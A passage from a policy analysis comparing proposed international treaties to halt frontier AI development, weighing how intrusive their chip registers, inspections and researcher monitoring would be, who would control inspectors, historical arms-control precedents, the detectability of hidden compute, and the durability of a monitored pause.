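| MIRI draft | Every chip and its work | Inspectors | Chip use; code and data for runs above 10²² FLOP | Chips moved or turned off, runs refused |
| **Researcher who has left** | | | | |
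| 2023 treaty | Evidence of danger, if still developing AI | No provision | No provision | No provision |
| Licence brief | Identity, when renting from a licensed provider | No provision | No provision | No provision |
| Conditional treaty | Identity, when renting computing power | No provision | No provision | No provision |
| Aguirre's plan | No provision | No provision | No provision | No provision |
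| Pause Button | Any high-performance chip they own | No provision | No provision | No provision |
| MIRI draft | Accidental restricted discoveries | American and Chinese interviewers | Current job, answers about research | No banned research, teaching or publication |

### How the order changes

The next table ranks the texts on the five questions about intrusiveness, with 1 as the most intrusive. For the last question, 1 means the fewest written protections for those under inspection. A dash means the text is too vague to rank.

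| Question | 2023 treaty | Licence brief | Conditional treaty | Aguirre's plan | Pause Button | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | 1 | 2 | – | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| What goes on the register? | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| What may inspectors see? | – | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| What may the body order? | – | 4 | 5 | 2= | 2= | 1 |
| What limits it? | – | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The MIRI draft ranks first on three questions, but it probably covers fewer people than two of the other texts. It would require clusters to be registered and some researchers to be monitored, but it would not cover ordinary users or most software firms. The 2023 treaty applies to anyone who uses a model above 10²¹ FLOP, which today would include most offices. ControlAI's application licence would apply to every firm that builds a product on a licensed model.

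The conditional treaty and Aguirre's plan rank in opposite order on the third and fourth questions. The conditional treaty would let auditors examine a company's most valuable secrets, but the strongest order it describes is a pause in developing one model. Aguirre's monitors would see little more than meter readings, but the authority behind them could stop every chip in a building. A company might therefore prefer Aguirre's plan if it feared theft more than a shutdown.

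The MIRI draft ranks first for orders, but either the United States or China could veto a CTB decision to turn off chips, refuse a training run or make a country merge its sites. Under a licensing system, the chips stop if the authority does nothing. If speed were the only criterion, the two hardware plans would rank first.

The MIRI draft's written limits offer the most protection. Its access logs, ban on removing storage devices and cap on challenge inspections matter more than they would in the other texts, because its inspectors would see so much. The Pause Button offers the least protection because it lists several grounds for refusing a licence and no way to appeal.

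### Restraint or missing detail

Some of the low rankings reflect deliberate choices. Aguirre wants to avoid intrusive surveillance, and he set his reporting thresholds high enough to spare small users. Scher and colleagues considered registering every loose chip but decided against it. They also left out payments to informants.

The 2023 treaty is vague because it leaves the difficult parts for later. The planned agency would have to check a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on every use of AI, civilian and military, so the finished system could easily be as intrusive as MIRI's. ControlAI's brief includes no right to enter a building, but this is probably also an omission, since the brief is only a few pages long. A regulator that could never visit a data centre would have few ways to confirm what its licence holders reported.

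The conditional treaty falls between the two. Scholefield and colleagues left the threshold to the institutes so that experts could adjust it, but a university cannot judge whether the threshold they set would be restrained. The treaty also has no provisions for researchers, which is easier to read as restraint because it would not ban any research.

Differences in length therefore distort the comparison. The MIRI draft looks severe partly because it describes what inspectors would do. But it leaves the definition of an AI chip and many of the monitoring methods to annexes that nobody has written, and these could make its demands lighter or heavier.

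### Inspections that already exist

Most of what the MIRI draft would do inside a data centre resembles what inspectors already do elsewhere. Scher and colleagues report that the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. According to IAEA figures they quote, the agency's 1,400 cameras and 400 sensors collect over a million pieces of encrypted data, and more than 23,000 seals keep material and equipment in place.

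Judging by these figures, the task would be much larger for AI. The IAEA has an average of about two cameras and 33 seals per facility. The company's data centre would hold 12,500 servers if each contained eight H100s. Putting one seal on each server would take more than half as many seals as the IAEA uses worldwide. Inspectors could use fewer seals by sealing racks or rooms instead, but they would then depend more on cameras to show that nobody had changed the equipment inside.

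The Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access than its basic inspections do, is the closest precedent for visits to undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues count 144 states under the protocol as of June 2025. Inspectors may look for undeclared nuclear material and interview site operators. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. The MIRI draft's 24-hour deadline for opening a suspected site is no stricter than this existing practice, although it would apply to many more kinds of building.

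The MIRI draft would require inspectors or instruments at a data centre at all times. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a milder model for inspecting private companies. At a plant that handles chemicals in the convention's second-highest risk class, inspectors may make at most two routine visits a year, each normally lasting no more than 96 hours. The United States passed a law in 1998 to make its own companies comply with the convention.

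The chemical rules would also burden the university less than the MIRI draft would. A laboratory may make up to 100 grams a year of the most dangerous chemicals for medical or other research without declaring it. The MIRI draft's allowance of 16 H100s serves the same purpose, but a well-equipped department would exceed it.

For permanent monitoring, the MIRI draft would put foreign inspectors inside private buildings. Its two main precedents each match only part of this arrangement. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, foreign inspectors monitored former missile plants, but from the perimeter. Resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants work inside private plants, but for the plant owner's own government. The IAEA does send foreign inspectors into private buildings, but they mainly account for nuclear material, which reveals much less about a company's business than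 its training code would.

There is some precedent for handing over technical secrets. Under the START I missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union shared nearly all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to play it back. Those secrets belonged to governments that had agreed to share them, whereas the MIRI draft would require a private firm to show its code to officials from two countries and wait for their written permission before starting work. Scher and colleagues cite no treaty with a similar rule. Their nearest example is a domestic one, the government inspectors in American slaughterhouses.

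The remote switch in the hardware plans is also new to arms control. No nuclear or chemical weapons treaty lets an outside body disable a member's equipment remotely.

International tracking of researchers' employment has the weakest precedent. Scher and colleagues cite the centre that found peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists, and Project Overcast, through which the United States hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War. Both programmes influenced where scientists worked by offering them jobs or money, but neither gave rival governments a continuing right to know where a private citizen was employed.

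Compulsory interviews have one strong precedent. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to question anyone in Iraq, in private, and to take people and their families abroad for the interview. The council imposed this on a single state, under threat of serious consequences, after years of disputes over inspections. The MIRI draft would have the United States and China accept interviews of their own citizens in peacetime, though an official from the citizen's own government could attend.

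## Who would control the inspectors

MIRI has published two draft treaties that set nearly the same limits on chips, training and research but differ on who would run the inspections. The earlier one, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) that every state could join and help to govern. Under the November 2025 draft, the United States and China would make the main decisions and oversee the Coalition Technical Body (CTB).

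### From a world agency to a council of two

MIRI modelled the ISIA on the organisation that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Every member state would have one vote in a conference that would set policy and the budget. A council of 15 would oversee the agency and its inspectors. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on it, and the conference would elect the other ten from different regions for two-year terms.

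The council's five permanent members would have no veto, and the ten elected members could outvote them on any question. Eight votes would be enough to send inspectors to a suspected site in any member state, including the United States or China.

The November draft changed most of the articles that give someone power over the inspected.

| Article | Earlier treaty | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
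| III, governing body | Conference of all members and a council of 15 | Council of the United States and China, which may add members |
| III, votes | Majority, or two-thirds to appoint or recall the Director-General | Consensus, and each council member can veto CTB decisions |
| III, budget | All members pay | Council members pay |
| IV, permitted training | ISIA reviews each report; 30 days' silence counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
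| IV, exemptions | Two-thirds of the council must agree | CTB decides, subject to veto |
| V, moving chips | ISIA may watch | CTB must approve |
| VI, selling chipmaking machines | ISIA weighs the risk | Council must agree unanimously |
| VII, controls in chips | No mention of remote shutdown | Council could switch chips off remotely |
| IX, researchers | ISIA interviews them and tracks their jobs and whereabouts | The United States and China interview them; CTB tracks their jobs |
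| X, suspected sites | Majority of the council approves; ISIA officials inspect | Council must agree unanimously; approved inspectors need not be agency staff |
| X, monitoring data | ISIA collects it | CTB passes everything to the United States and China |
| XII, use of force | Council reviews it and reports to the conference | Council reviews it |
| XIV, amendments | Any member can propose or block one | Council decides alone |

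The notes to the earlier text already gave many of the reasons for these changes. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that governments might refuse to give an international agency so much authority, or might doubt that it could stay independent of its strongest members. The book suggests starting instead with a narrow agreement between the United States and China, which would require each country to give up the least autonomy.

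In the November draft, Scher and colleagues largely adopt this alternative but still invite other states to join. They argue that decision-making should reflect the "underlying geopolitical realities" and that a small council could change the rules faster. They also expect both countries to insist on verifying compliance for themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their missile treaties. They leave some changes unexplained, such as dropping the tracking of researchers' whereabouts.

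The missile treaties are a good precedent for the United States and China inspecting each other, but not for their inspecting other countries. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties, expects that a multilateral AI treaty will need a new model, probably a hybrid of existing ones. The November draft is such a hybrid, since it applies a two-country style of inspection to a global treaty.

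### Consensus, vetoes and emergency changes

Under Article III, the council can act only if all its members agree. If they disagree, the existing rules stay in place, so neither the United States nor China could relax the halt alone. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term political pressure.

But neither could lower the limit alone. Suppose training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year despite the research ban, and the council went two years without agreeing on a lower limit. A permitted training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could then produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start of that period, more than DeepSeek-V3 took.

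If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the CTB, could immediately change the training thresholds, the size of a covered chip cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The earlier treaty has the same emergency power, but a majority of the council could extend a change, whereas under the November draft either the United States or China could end it.

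For example, the Director-General might learn of a more efficient training method and lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. A company halfway through an approved run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would have to stop. If China then withheld its consent, the company could resume a month later, but the draft provides no compensation for the delay. It also leaves unclear whether a council member could veto the change during the 30 days, or whether the Director-General could issue the same order again on day 31.

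An emergency change to the cluster size would be harder to carry out. Governments have 120 days to find and consolidate clusters when the treaty begins, but the emergency change would last only 30 days. Newly covered owners would have no grace period.

The council would also choose the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. Since both countries would have to agree on any appointment or dismissal, either could block the dismissal of a Director-General it liked or leave the post empty by rejecting every candidate.

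Article XIV makes the treaty easy for the two countries to change. Under the November draft, an amendment would take effect once the council agreed. The earlier text would have required a third of the members to support considering an amendment, and a single objection would then have defeated it. In the November draft, other members would have no vote. They would receive the proposal with an explanation, and could attend a review conference every three years and recommend their own amendments, which the council would have to consider but could reject.

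### What this means for a third country

Suppose India joined without a seat on the council, and an Indian company wanted to train a medical model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The United States and China would already have the data centre's entry in the chip register. India would not have the same right to see their registers, although the council could share sensitive information with members it invited to a discussion.

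The American and Chinese inspectors who had to approve the run would face no deadline and would not have to explain a refusal. If the Chinese inspector refused because a Chinese company sold a competing product, the Indian company would have little chance of proving it. Under the earlier treaty, the ISIA would keep the details of the run from other governments unless it found a violation. It could extend its 30-day review without limit, but India could appeal an excessive delay to the Director-General or the council.

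India could complain about its treatment under Article XI of the November draft, but the complaint would eventually go to the United States and China. The United States could veto an Indian request to inspect an American site, but India would have no vote on inspections of Indian sites. Its main protection would be the right to approve the inspectors.

The register would also give the two strongest military powers the exact locations to strike. MIRI acknowledged this danger in the notes to the earlier treaty, using Iran to show that concentrating equipment makes it easier to destroy. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to keep its working centrifuges at two sites, Natanz and Fordow, and Israel and the United States bombed both in June 2025. MIRI left this example out of the November draft's discussion of chip consolidation.

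If the United States and China later amended the treaty against India's wishes, India could leave only by giving up or disabling its covered chips, so the right to withdraw would be a weak check on the council.

India might still join, because it would keep access to AI chips that outsiders could not normally buy, pay nothing toward the CTB's regular budget, and gain some protection from superintelligence built elsewhere. It could also ask for a council seat. But a seat comes with a veto, so the existing members would have a reason to keep the council small.

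### Letting many states stop a project

A 2026 proposal for multi-sovereign control would give every participating state some power to monitor dangerous AI development and help stop it. An international organisation would concentrate most of the computing power used for frontier AI in a few secure facilities and develop AI there. The organisation would have a strong executive, modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which integrated the industries of countries that had recently been at war.

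This would not necessarily halt development, because the organisation would build advanced systems itself, as the joint laboratories in ControlAI's plans might. But a large enough minority of members could impose a pause even if the organisation wanted to continue.

The proposal separates enforcement by the organisation from enforcement by states:

- **The organisation** could cut off a state that broke the rules, first from the best AI models, then from all advanced models and finally from computing power. Stronger penalties would need more votes.
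- **A group of states** could switch off chips remotely. The proposal suggests a threshold of about 30% of members, but allows for a higher one, possibly above half.
- **A single state** could attack a facility as a last resort. The facilities would be far from cities to limit casualties.

With 40 members and a 30% threshold, any 12 could shut down a dangerous project, even if the United States and China agreed to ignore it. Under the MIRI draft, such an agreement could protect the project. But 12 governments with a shared grievance over trade could also shut down AI services for everyone else. A higher threshold would make such abuse less likely, but would also make it easier for governments to shield a dangerous project.

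Power would be shared less equally than it sounds, because only states with suitable weapons could attack a facility. Monitoring would go further than in the MIRI draft. The organisation would watch every interaction between AI systems and the outside world, partly to prevent one country from keeping an AI-made technology to itself. India would have more say over the inspectors than under the MIRI draft, but the inspectors would see much more of what Indians did with AI.

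### How the United States used inspections in Iraq

A powerful state has used international inspections for its own purposes before. The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to oversee the elimination of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Many of its inspectors were experts on loan from governments.

The Clinton administration confirmed in January 1999 that it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. UNSCOM had asked for this help. American officials passed on only the material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Newspapers reported that intelligence gained through UNSCOM's work helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes. The administration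 replied that UN resolutions called for such assistance, and that Iraq was to blame because the same services guarded both its weapons and its leaders.

Reports of a separate operation were more damaging. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* recounts a *Washington Post* story, based on unnamed officials, about equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. American technicians installed the equipment in 1996 and reportedly hid antennas inside it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders. The interception had nothing to do with banned weapons, and UNSCOM's leaders denied knowing about it. In CBS News's *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged intelligence gathering but maintained that all of it supported UNSCOM's work.

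Iraq had already stopped the inspections in 1998, before these reports appeared. A UN panel concluded that most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes were gone, so UNSCOM had achieved much of its purpose despite the spying. But the scandal badly damaged UNSCOM's credibility, and the Security Council replaced it in December 1999. UNSCOM's chairman, his predecessor and the UN Secretary-General worried that the allegations would make future arms-control agreements harder to verify.

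The panel wanted monitoring in Iraq to be at least as intrusive as before, but recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible. MIRI's second text instead shifts inspection from agency staff towards officials from the United States and China. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* also proposes placing inspectors from these two countries inside AI laboratories.

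In Iraq, the United States obtained extra intelligence by keeping material from the inspectors or, reportedly, by deceiving them. Under the November draft, the United States and China would both be entitled to all the CTB's information. Each would have some reason not to misuse the inspections, because the other's inspectors would be working on its territory. India could not retaliate in this way, so its position would be closer to Iraq's, although it would have joined voluntarily.

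Monitoring equipment would need safeguards too. Article VII in both texts allows cameras and devices that measure network traffic, but does not give the host country a right to examine them before installation. A neutral laboratory could check each design and seal the approved devices. This would make hidden antennas less likely without reducing what inspectors may see.

### Would a halt protect against authoritarian rule?

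Governments could also use the treaty's powers against their own people. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that centralised data centres, monitored training and the tracking of researchers could help an authoritarian government. They argue that unchecked development is more dangerous, because the few people who control a private company's superintelligence might keep their power permanently. A halt would give governments time to create institutions that could prevent this.

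The reply is a good argument for having a treaty rather than none. It is much weaker against someone who wants a halt with better controls, because the earlier MIRI treaty would also stop superintelligence, and it would not put the United States and China in charge.

A few people could rule through superintelligence only if they could control it, which the drafters consider unlikely. The main argument for the treaty is that developers do not know how to make such a system safe. If the drafters are right, extinction is the greater danger. That would justify accepting some risk of authoritarian rule, but it would not make the monitoring harder to abuse.

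Scher and colleagues add that many of the powers are not new, since the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans. But this is unlikely to reassure people who distrust those powers.

Shared international control, a suggested safeguard, would protect governments more than individuals. The United States would object if China used inspections to steal American secrets, but it would have less reason to object if China used the research ban to silence a Chinese scientist, especially if a dispute might endanger the treaty. A Chinese official sitting in on the scientist's interview could also discourage the scientist from speaking freely.

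These powers might last for decades. The November draft suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as years of successful research on making AI safe, but does not specify the details. Either council member could keep the restrictions in force by refusing to agree that the conditions had been met.

### Safeguards in the two MIRI texts

Both MIRI texts protect secrets in several ways, but give companies and individuals almost no means of challenging a decision.

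| Safeguard | Earlier treaty | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| General duty to protect secrets | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised and logged access to training data | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on inspectors removing data from a training site | No | Yes |
| Details of lawful training runs withheld from other states | Yes | No, the United States and China receive them |
| Inspected state approves inspectors for suspected sites | Yes | Yes |
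| Home government may oversee researchers' interviews | No | Yes |
| Specific rule against revealing informants' identities | Yes | Yes |
| Appeal against delays in approving training | Yes, for states | No |
| Appeal for companies and individuals | No | No |
| Independent court | No | No |
| Written reasons for refusing a training run | No | No |
| End date for the powers | No | No |

National courts could fill some of these gaps. An American company could sue the US government for compensation if it seized the company's chips. But a national court normally cannot give orders to an international body, and an Indian judge could not make a Chinese inspector approve a training run. Many researchers also live in countries whose courts would not rule against the government on a matter of national security.

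The multi-sovereign proposal places more checks on the organisation's leaders. Member states would appoint them for fixed terms, national authorities would oversee the organisation's work continuously, and a parliament could dismiss the executive. These checks would still work mainly through governments and politicians, but a company that lost its computing power because of a mistake would need a quicker and more direct remedy.

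Negotiators could add an independent tribunal to the November draft without weakening the halt. Training could stay suspended while the tribunal heard an appeal, so a company could not finish a dangerous run in the meantime. The tribunal could hear appeals against urgent decisions within the 30 days that an emergency change lasts.

A treaty could also combine the two MIRI texts. The United States and China would inspect each other directly, as the November draft proposes. Agency employees would inspect all other members under the earlier treaty's confidentiality rules. The two powers would receive proof that other members were complying, but not the code or customer records behind it. They might object that they could not fully trust the agency's word, although India would have to rely on it too.

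## Would the monitoring be enough, and could it be lighter?

Some critics of a monitored halt expect a determined government to evade the inspectors, so that only honest states would stop. Others think the inspectors would learn far more than the danger justifies. Both could be right about the same treaty, because rules that burden every university might still miss a secret military site.

### How much hidden computing power investigators could find

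The best public estimate of missing chips comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

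Monitors could also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. The sites Epoch had located held only 15% of the chips, although it searched only for large sites and used only public sources.

A million chips is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, and a real one would almost certainly be much smaller. A million H100s would draw 700 megawatts before cooling, which would be very hard to hide.

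The satellite limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents reflects how data centres are cooled. A site of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have them. In one test, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. Ten megawatts is roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need with cooling. Four is a small sample, but the result fits what engineers know about cooling equipment.

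Electricity records are also less useful for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres exceed 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s, and millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of power.

All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Even a site of 10,000 could exceed MIRI's training cap within two days. The first complaint is therefore well founded, at least when a capable government is doing the hiding.

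The weakness mostly applies to chips that exist when the treaty begins. Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about chips that inspectors already monitor, because inspectors could cut the power if other methods failed. They are also fairly confident about new chips, because governments could halt production at a handful of factories. If no new chips reached a hidden site, its equipment would age and fail within several years, though better training methods could offset some of that decline.

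### Six kinds of check on a large data centre

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examined how states could check one another's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Most of the team work at the research organisation RAND, and they interviewed 18 experts. They write that inspectors must confirm both that declared work follows the rules and that nobody is doing undeclared work, in known data centres or hidden ones. They describe six largely independent "layers" of evidence that could help.

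| Layer | Evidence it could provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of what each chip did | States may not trust the supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Devices on network cables | Data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Some technical problems remain unsolved |
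| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Signs of hidden sites or false declarations | Other states find it hard to check |

The last three are available now. The first three can probably be circumvented until engineers solve the problems that Baker and colleagues list. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to each, so they expect states could eventually verify compliance with confidence.

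Combining monitoring methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. If three methods each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a secret project, together they would have an 87.5% chance. But whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on staff revealing something. A government that chose a small, loyal team could defeat both at once, and intelligence agencies would have fewer people to recruit.

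Monitoring could be lighter if it left out small users, as Baker and colleagues deliberately do. A regime with the same scope would not cover a university with 64 H100s, but it would need a higher limit on training. A thousand H100s at full speed reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months, so a treaty that ignored sites with fewer than that could plausibly enforce the 10²⁵ ceiling that Al Ramiah and colleagues give as an example, but not MIRI's lower cap. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, even the higher ceiling would permit much more capable models after two years.

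### Why the time to respond gets shorter

Detecting a violation is useful only if other states still have time to act. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how that time changes during a pause. Gan wanted to test proposals such as Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040.

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop making their AI more capable. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader needs to find out and restart its own programme before the follower overtakes it. Gan calls the time the leader has to do this the response window.

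The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, twice the follower's lag. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from learning what the leader has already done. It has less left to learn as it gets closer, so it must cover the last part of the gap mainly through its own, slower research.

The pause stops research on more capable AI but does not stop either country from adding chips. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months. Because each extra chip adds less than the one before, research capacity doubles only once a year. A follower that waits a year before cheating therefore begins with twice the research capacity, although its visible position has not changed. It would catch up in 8.6 months instead of 12, or in 5.7 months if it waited two years.

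To find out when an agreement would fail, Gan assigns each country a payoff for every outcome:

- 2.5 if both countries pause
- 3.2 if it cheats and the other country does not respond in time
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other advances

These figures combine the value of survival, the value of controlling the technology, the cost of development and the chance of catastrophe. Gan sets that chance at 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

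The date then follows in four steps:

1. **The temptation to cheat.** A cheat who is found out in time ends up in a race and gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The gamble is worth no more than cooperating, at 2.5, if the chance of discovery is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%.
2. **The monitoring needed.** Discoveries arrive at random, at an average rate of *m* a month, so the chance of one within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For this to reach 32%, *m* × *w* must be at least 0.383.
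3. **The monitoring each country will pay for.** Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, and monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*. Neither will accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 a month, which is about one discovery every 18 months.
4. **The shortest workable window.** At that rate, the window must last at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to this level 18.9 months into the pause.

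| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, cooperation is worth less than the 1.0 each country would get from racing. Inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither government would want to pay for them.

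The 18.9-month figure is only illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence from real governments, and the figure is very sensitive to them. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, neither side would sign. Either a two-month delay in restarting or a doubling of computing power every three months would shorten the agreement to 10.9 months. An agreement between closer rivals would be harder still. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and remained six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for the agreement to begin at the original monitoring cost.

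Two of the assumptions may make a pause look more durable than it is. The model requires only enough monitoring to make cheating a bad bet. At that level, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time, which governments that fear extinction from a single failure would hardly accept. To hold the success rate to 10% at the start of the pause, the countries would need about 0.19 discoveries a month, more than three times what either would pay for. The model also assumes the leader's own cheating would take a fixed 12 months to become decisive. If that period shrank as well, the agreement could fail in month 12.4.

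Other assumptions are too pessimistic for a treaty like MIRI's. Gan assumes that the follower can run its whole normal programme in secret, but under chip monitoring it would have only its hidden chips. Gan also assumes that the follower gains a decisive advantage by temporarily overtaking the frozen leader, even though in the baseline example the leader would restart on schedule and still finish first. Finally, Gan assumes that the window shrinks as computing power grows, but the MIRI draft would let its council cap chip production, which would slow the shrinking or nearly stop it.

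As a remedy, Gan proposes that both countries do the same safety research during the pause and let inspectors verify it. This would make cooperation safer and so more valuable, which in the example extends the agreement to month 25.5. That is still much shorter than the five years of Plan A or the decades the MIRI draft is meant to last.

### Three inspections or seven

Gan counts the resources that monitoring requires but leaves out the secrets it reveals, which may matter more to governments. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses the nuclear test-ban talks to show how states bargain over this loss of secrecy.

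In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven. Each side saw some need for inspections because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. According to Daley, the two numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would tolerate and how much access it would give in return, rather than a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection.

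Opponents of a nuclear test ban argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how well it would work in practice or what other traces it would leave, so opponents stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of discovery. Opponents of an AI treaty could similarly treat every conceivable way of hiding chips as proof that verification is impossible.

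The MIRI draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country is a similar political number. Tens of thousands of data centres worldwide are big enough for 100 H100s, so 20 visits would achieve little unless intelligence had already narrowed the search. Whether 20 is enough depends on how good that intelligence is, which neither side would want to disclose.

Daley argues that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder. Software that can recognise a forbidden training run from power and network records can also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. The inspected government might release less data in response, and the other side would then ask for more access to make up for it.

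His main remedy is to design monitoring so that the inspected state can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He also wants the two sides to test methods together before their negotiating positions harden. Nuclear experts did this successfully for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but over two decades, which would be much too slow on Gan's figures and at the present pace of AI.

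### When existing models can do research

Scher and colleagues focus on training because inspectors can verify much more easily that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing model is not doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they assumed that existing models could contribute little to such research, but that is no longer a safe assumption.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. Between March and October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did best at monitoring training runs (79%) and much worse at writing the code that runs models for customers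 (25%).

Anthropic measured something slightly different, the share of its research and development that its model Claude leads. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. The share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. None of the measured work was fully autonomous, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation.

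Neither company's figures show how much faster AI could improve during a halt. Much of the work they cover supports large experiments that the MIRI draft would forbid, so an agent's skill at monitoring training runs would be of little use. But Barnett's study of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 suggests that many innovations need only small experiments. An agent running on permitted chips could propose such innovations, and its owner could test them on a small cluster unknown to inspectors.

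Delay also makes the problem worse. A treaty signed in 2027 would leave the models of 2027 in use, and they will probably be better at research than those of 2026. Scher and colleagues warned that if capabilities kept advancing, it might become impossible to verify that chips were doing only permitted work.

### What monitoring of inference would reveal

To stop permitted models from doing forbidden research, inspectors would need some information about how people use them. The least intrusive approach would record only how much computing power each customer uses and for how long. Inspectors might then spot a company running thousands of agents around the clock, but a drug developer's usage could look the same. To tell the two apart, a person or an automated system would have to examine the customers' requests and the models' answers.

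Those records are far more personal than a training log. People ask AI models about illnesses, divorces and debts, companies use them to work on unreleased products, and governments give them confidential documents. Under the MIRI draft's sharing rule, a conversation flagged in India could end up with the American and Chinese governments.

Software would have to do most of the reading. Anthropic's oversight of AI agents on its own systems gives some idea of the scale. In August 2026 those agents made more than a billion decisions, and IT之家 reports that a real-time monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those go to human reviewers.

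A treaty body would face a much larger task if it monitored the public. Suppose a service handled 100 million conversations a day and its filter flagged one in a thousand. If each reviewer could read 100 a day, the body would need 1,000 reviewers for that service alone. Nearly all the people whose conversations they read would have done nothing wrong.

Monitoring could be narrower than this and spare most of the public. The company could run the filter itself and report only the most suspicious cases, while inspectors tested the filter with sample requests. Inspectors could also concentrate on AI developers and the very largest customers, since serious automated research would probably need many agents working for long periods. AI Frontiers suggests examining the jobs that use the most computing power, limiting how long agents may work without supervision, and watching how much computing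 power a company uses to run models internally.

None of the drafts' monitoring provisions would cover someone who downloaded an open model and ran it on their own machines. The 16 H100-equivalents that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could run some quite capable models. Closing this gap would require lowering the hardware limit or monitoring private computers.

### The case for slowing down

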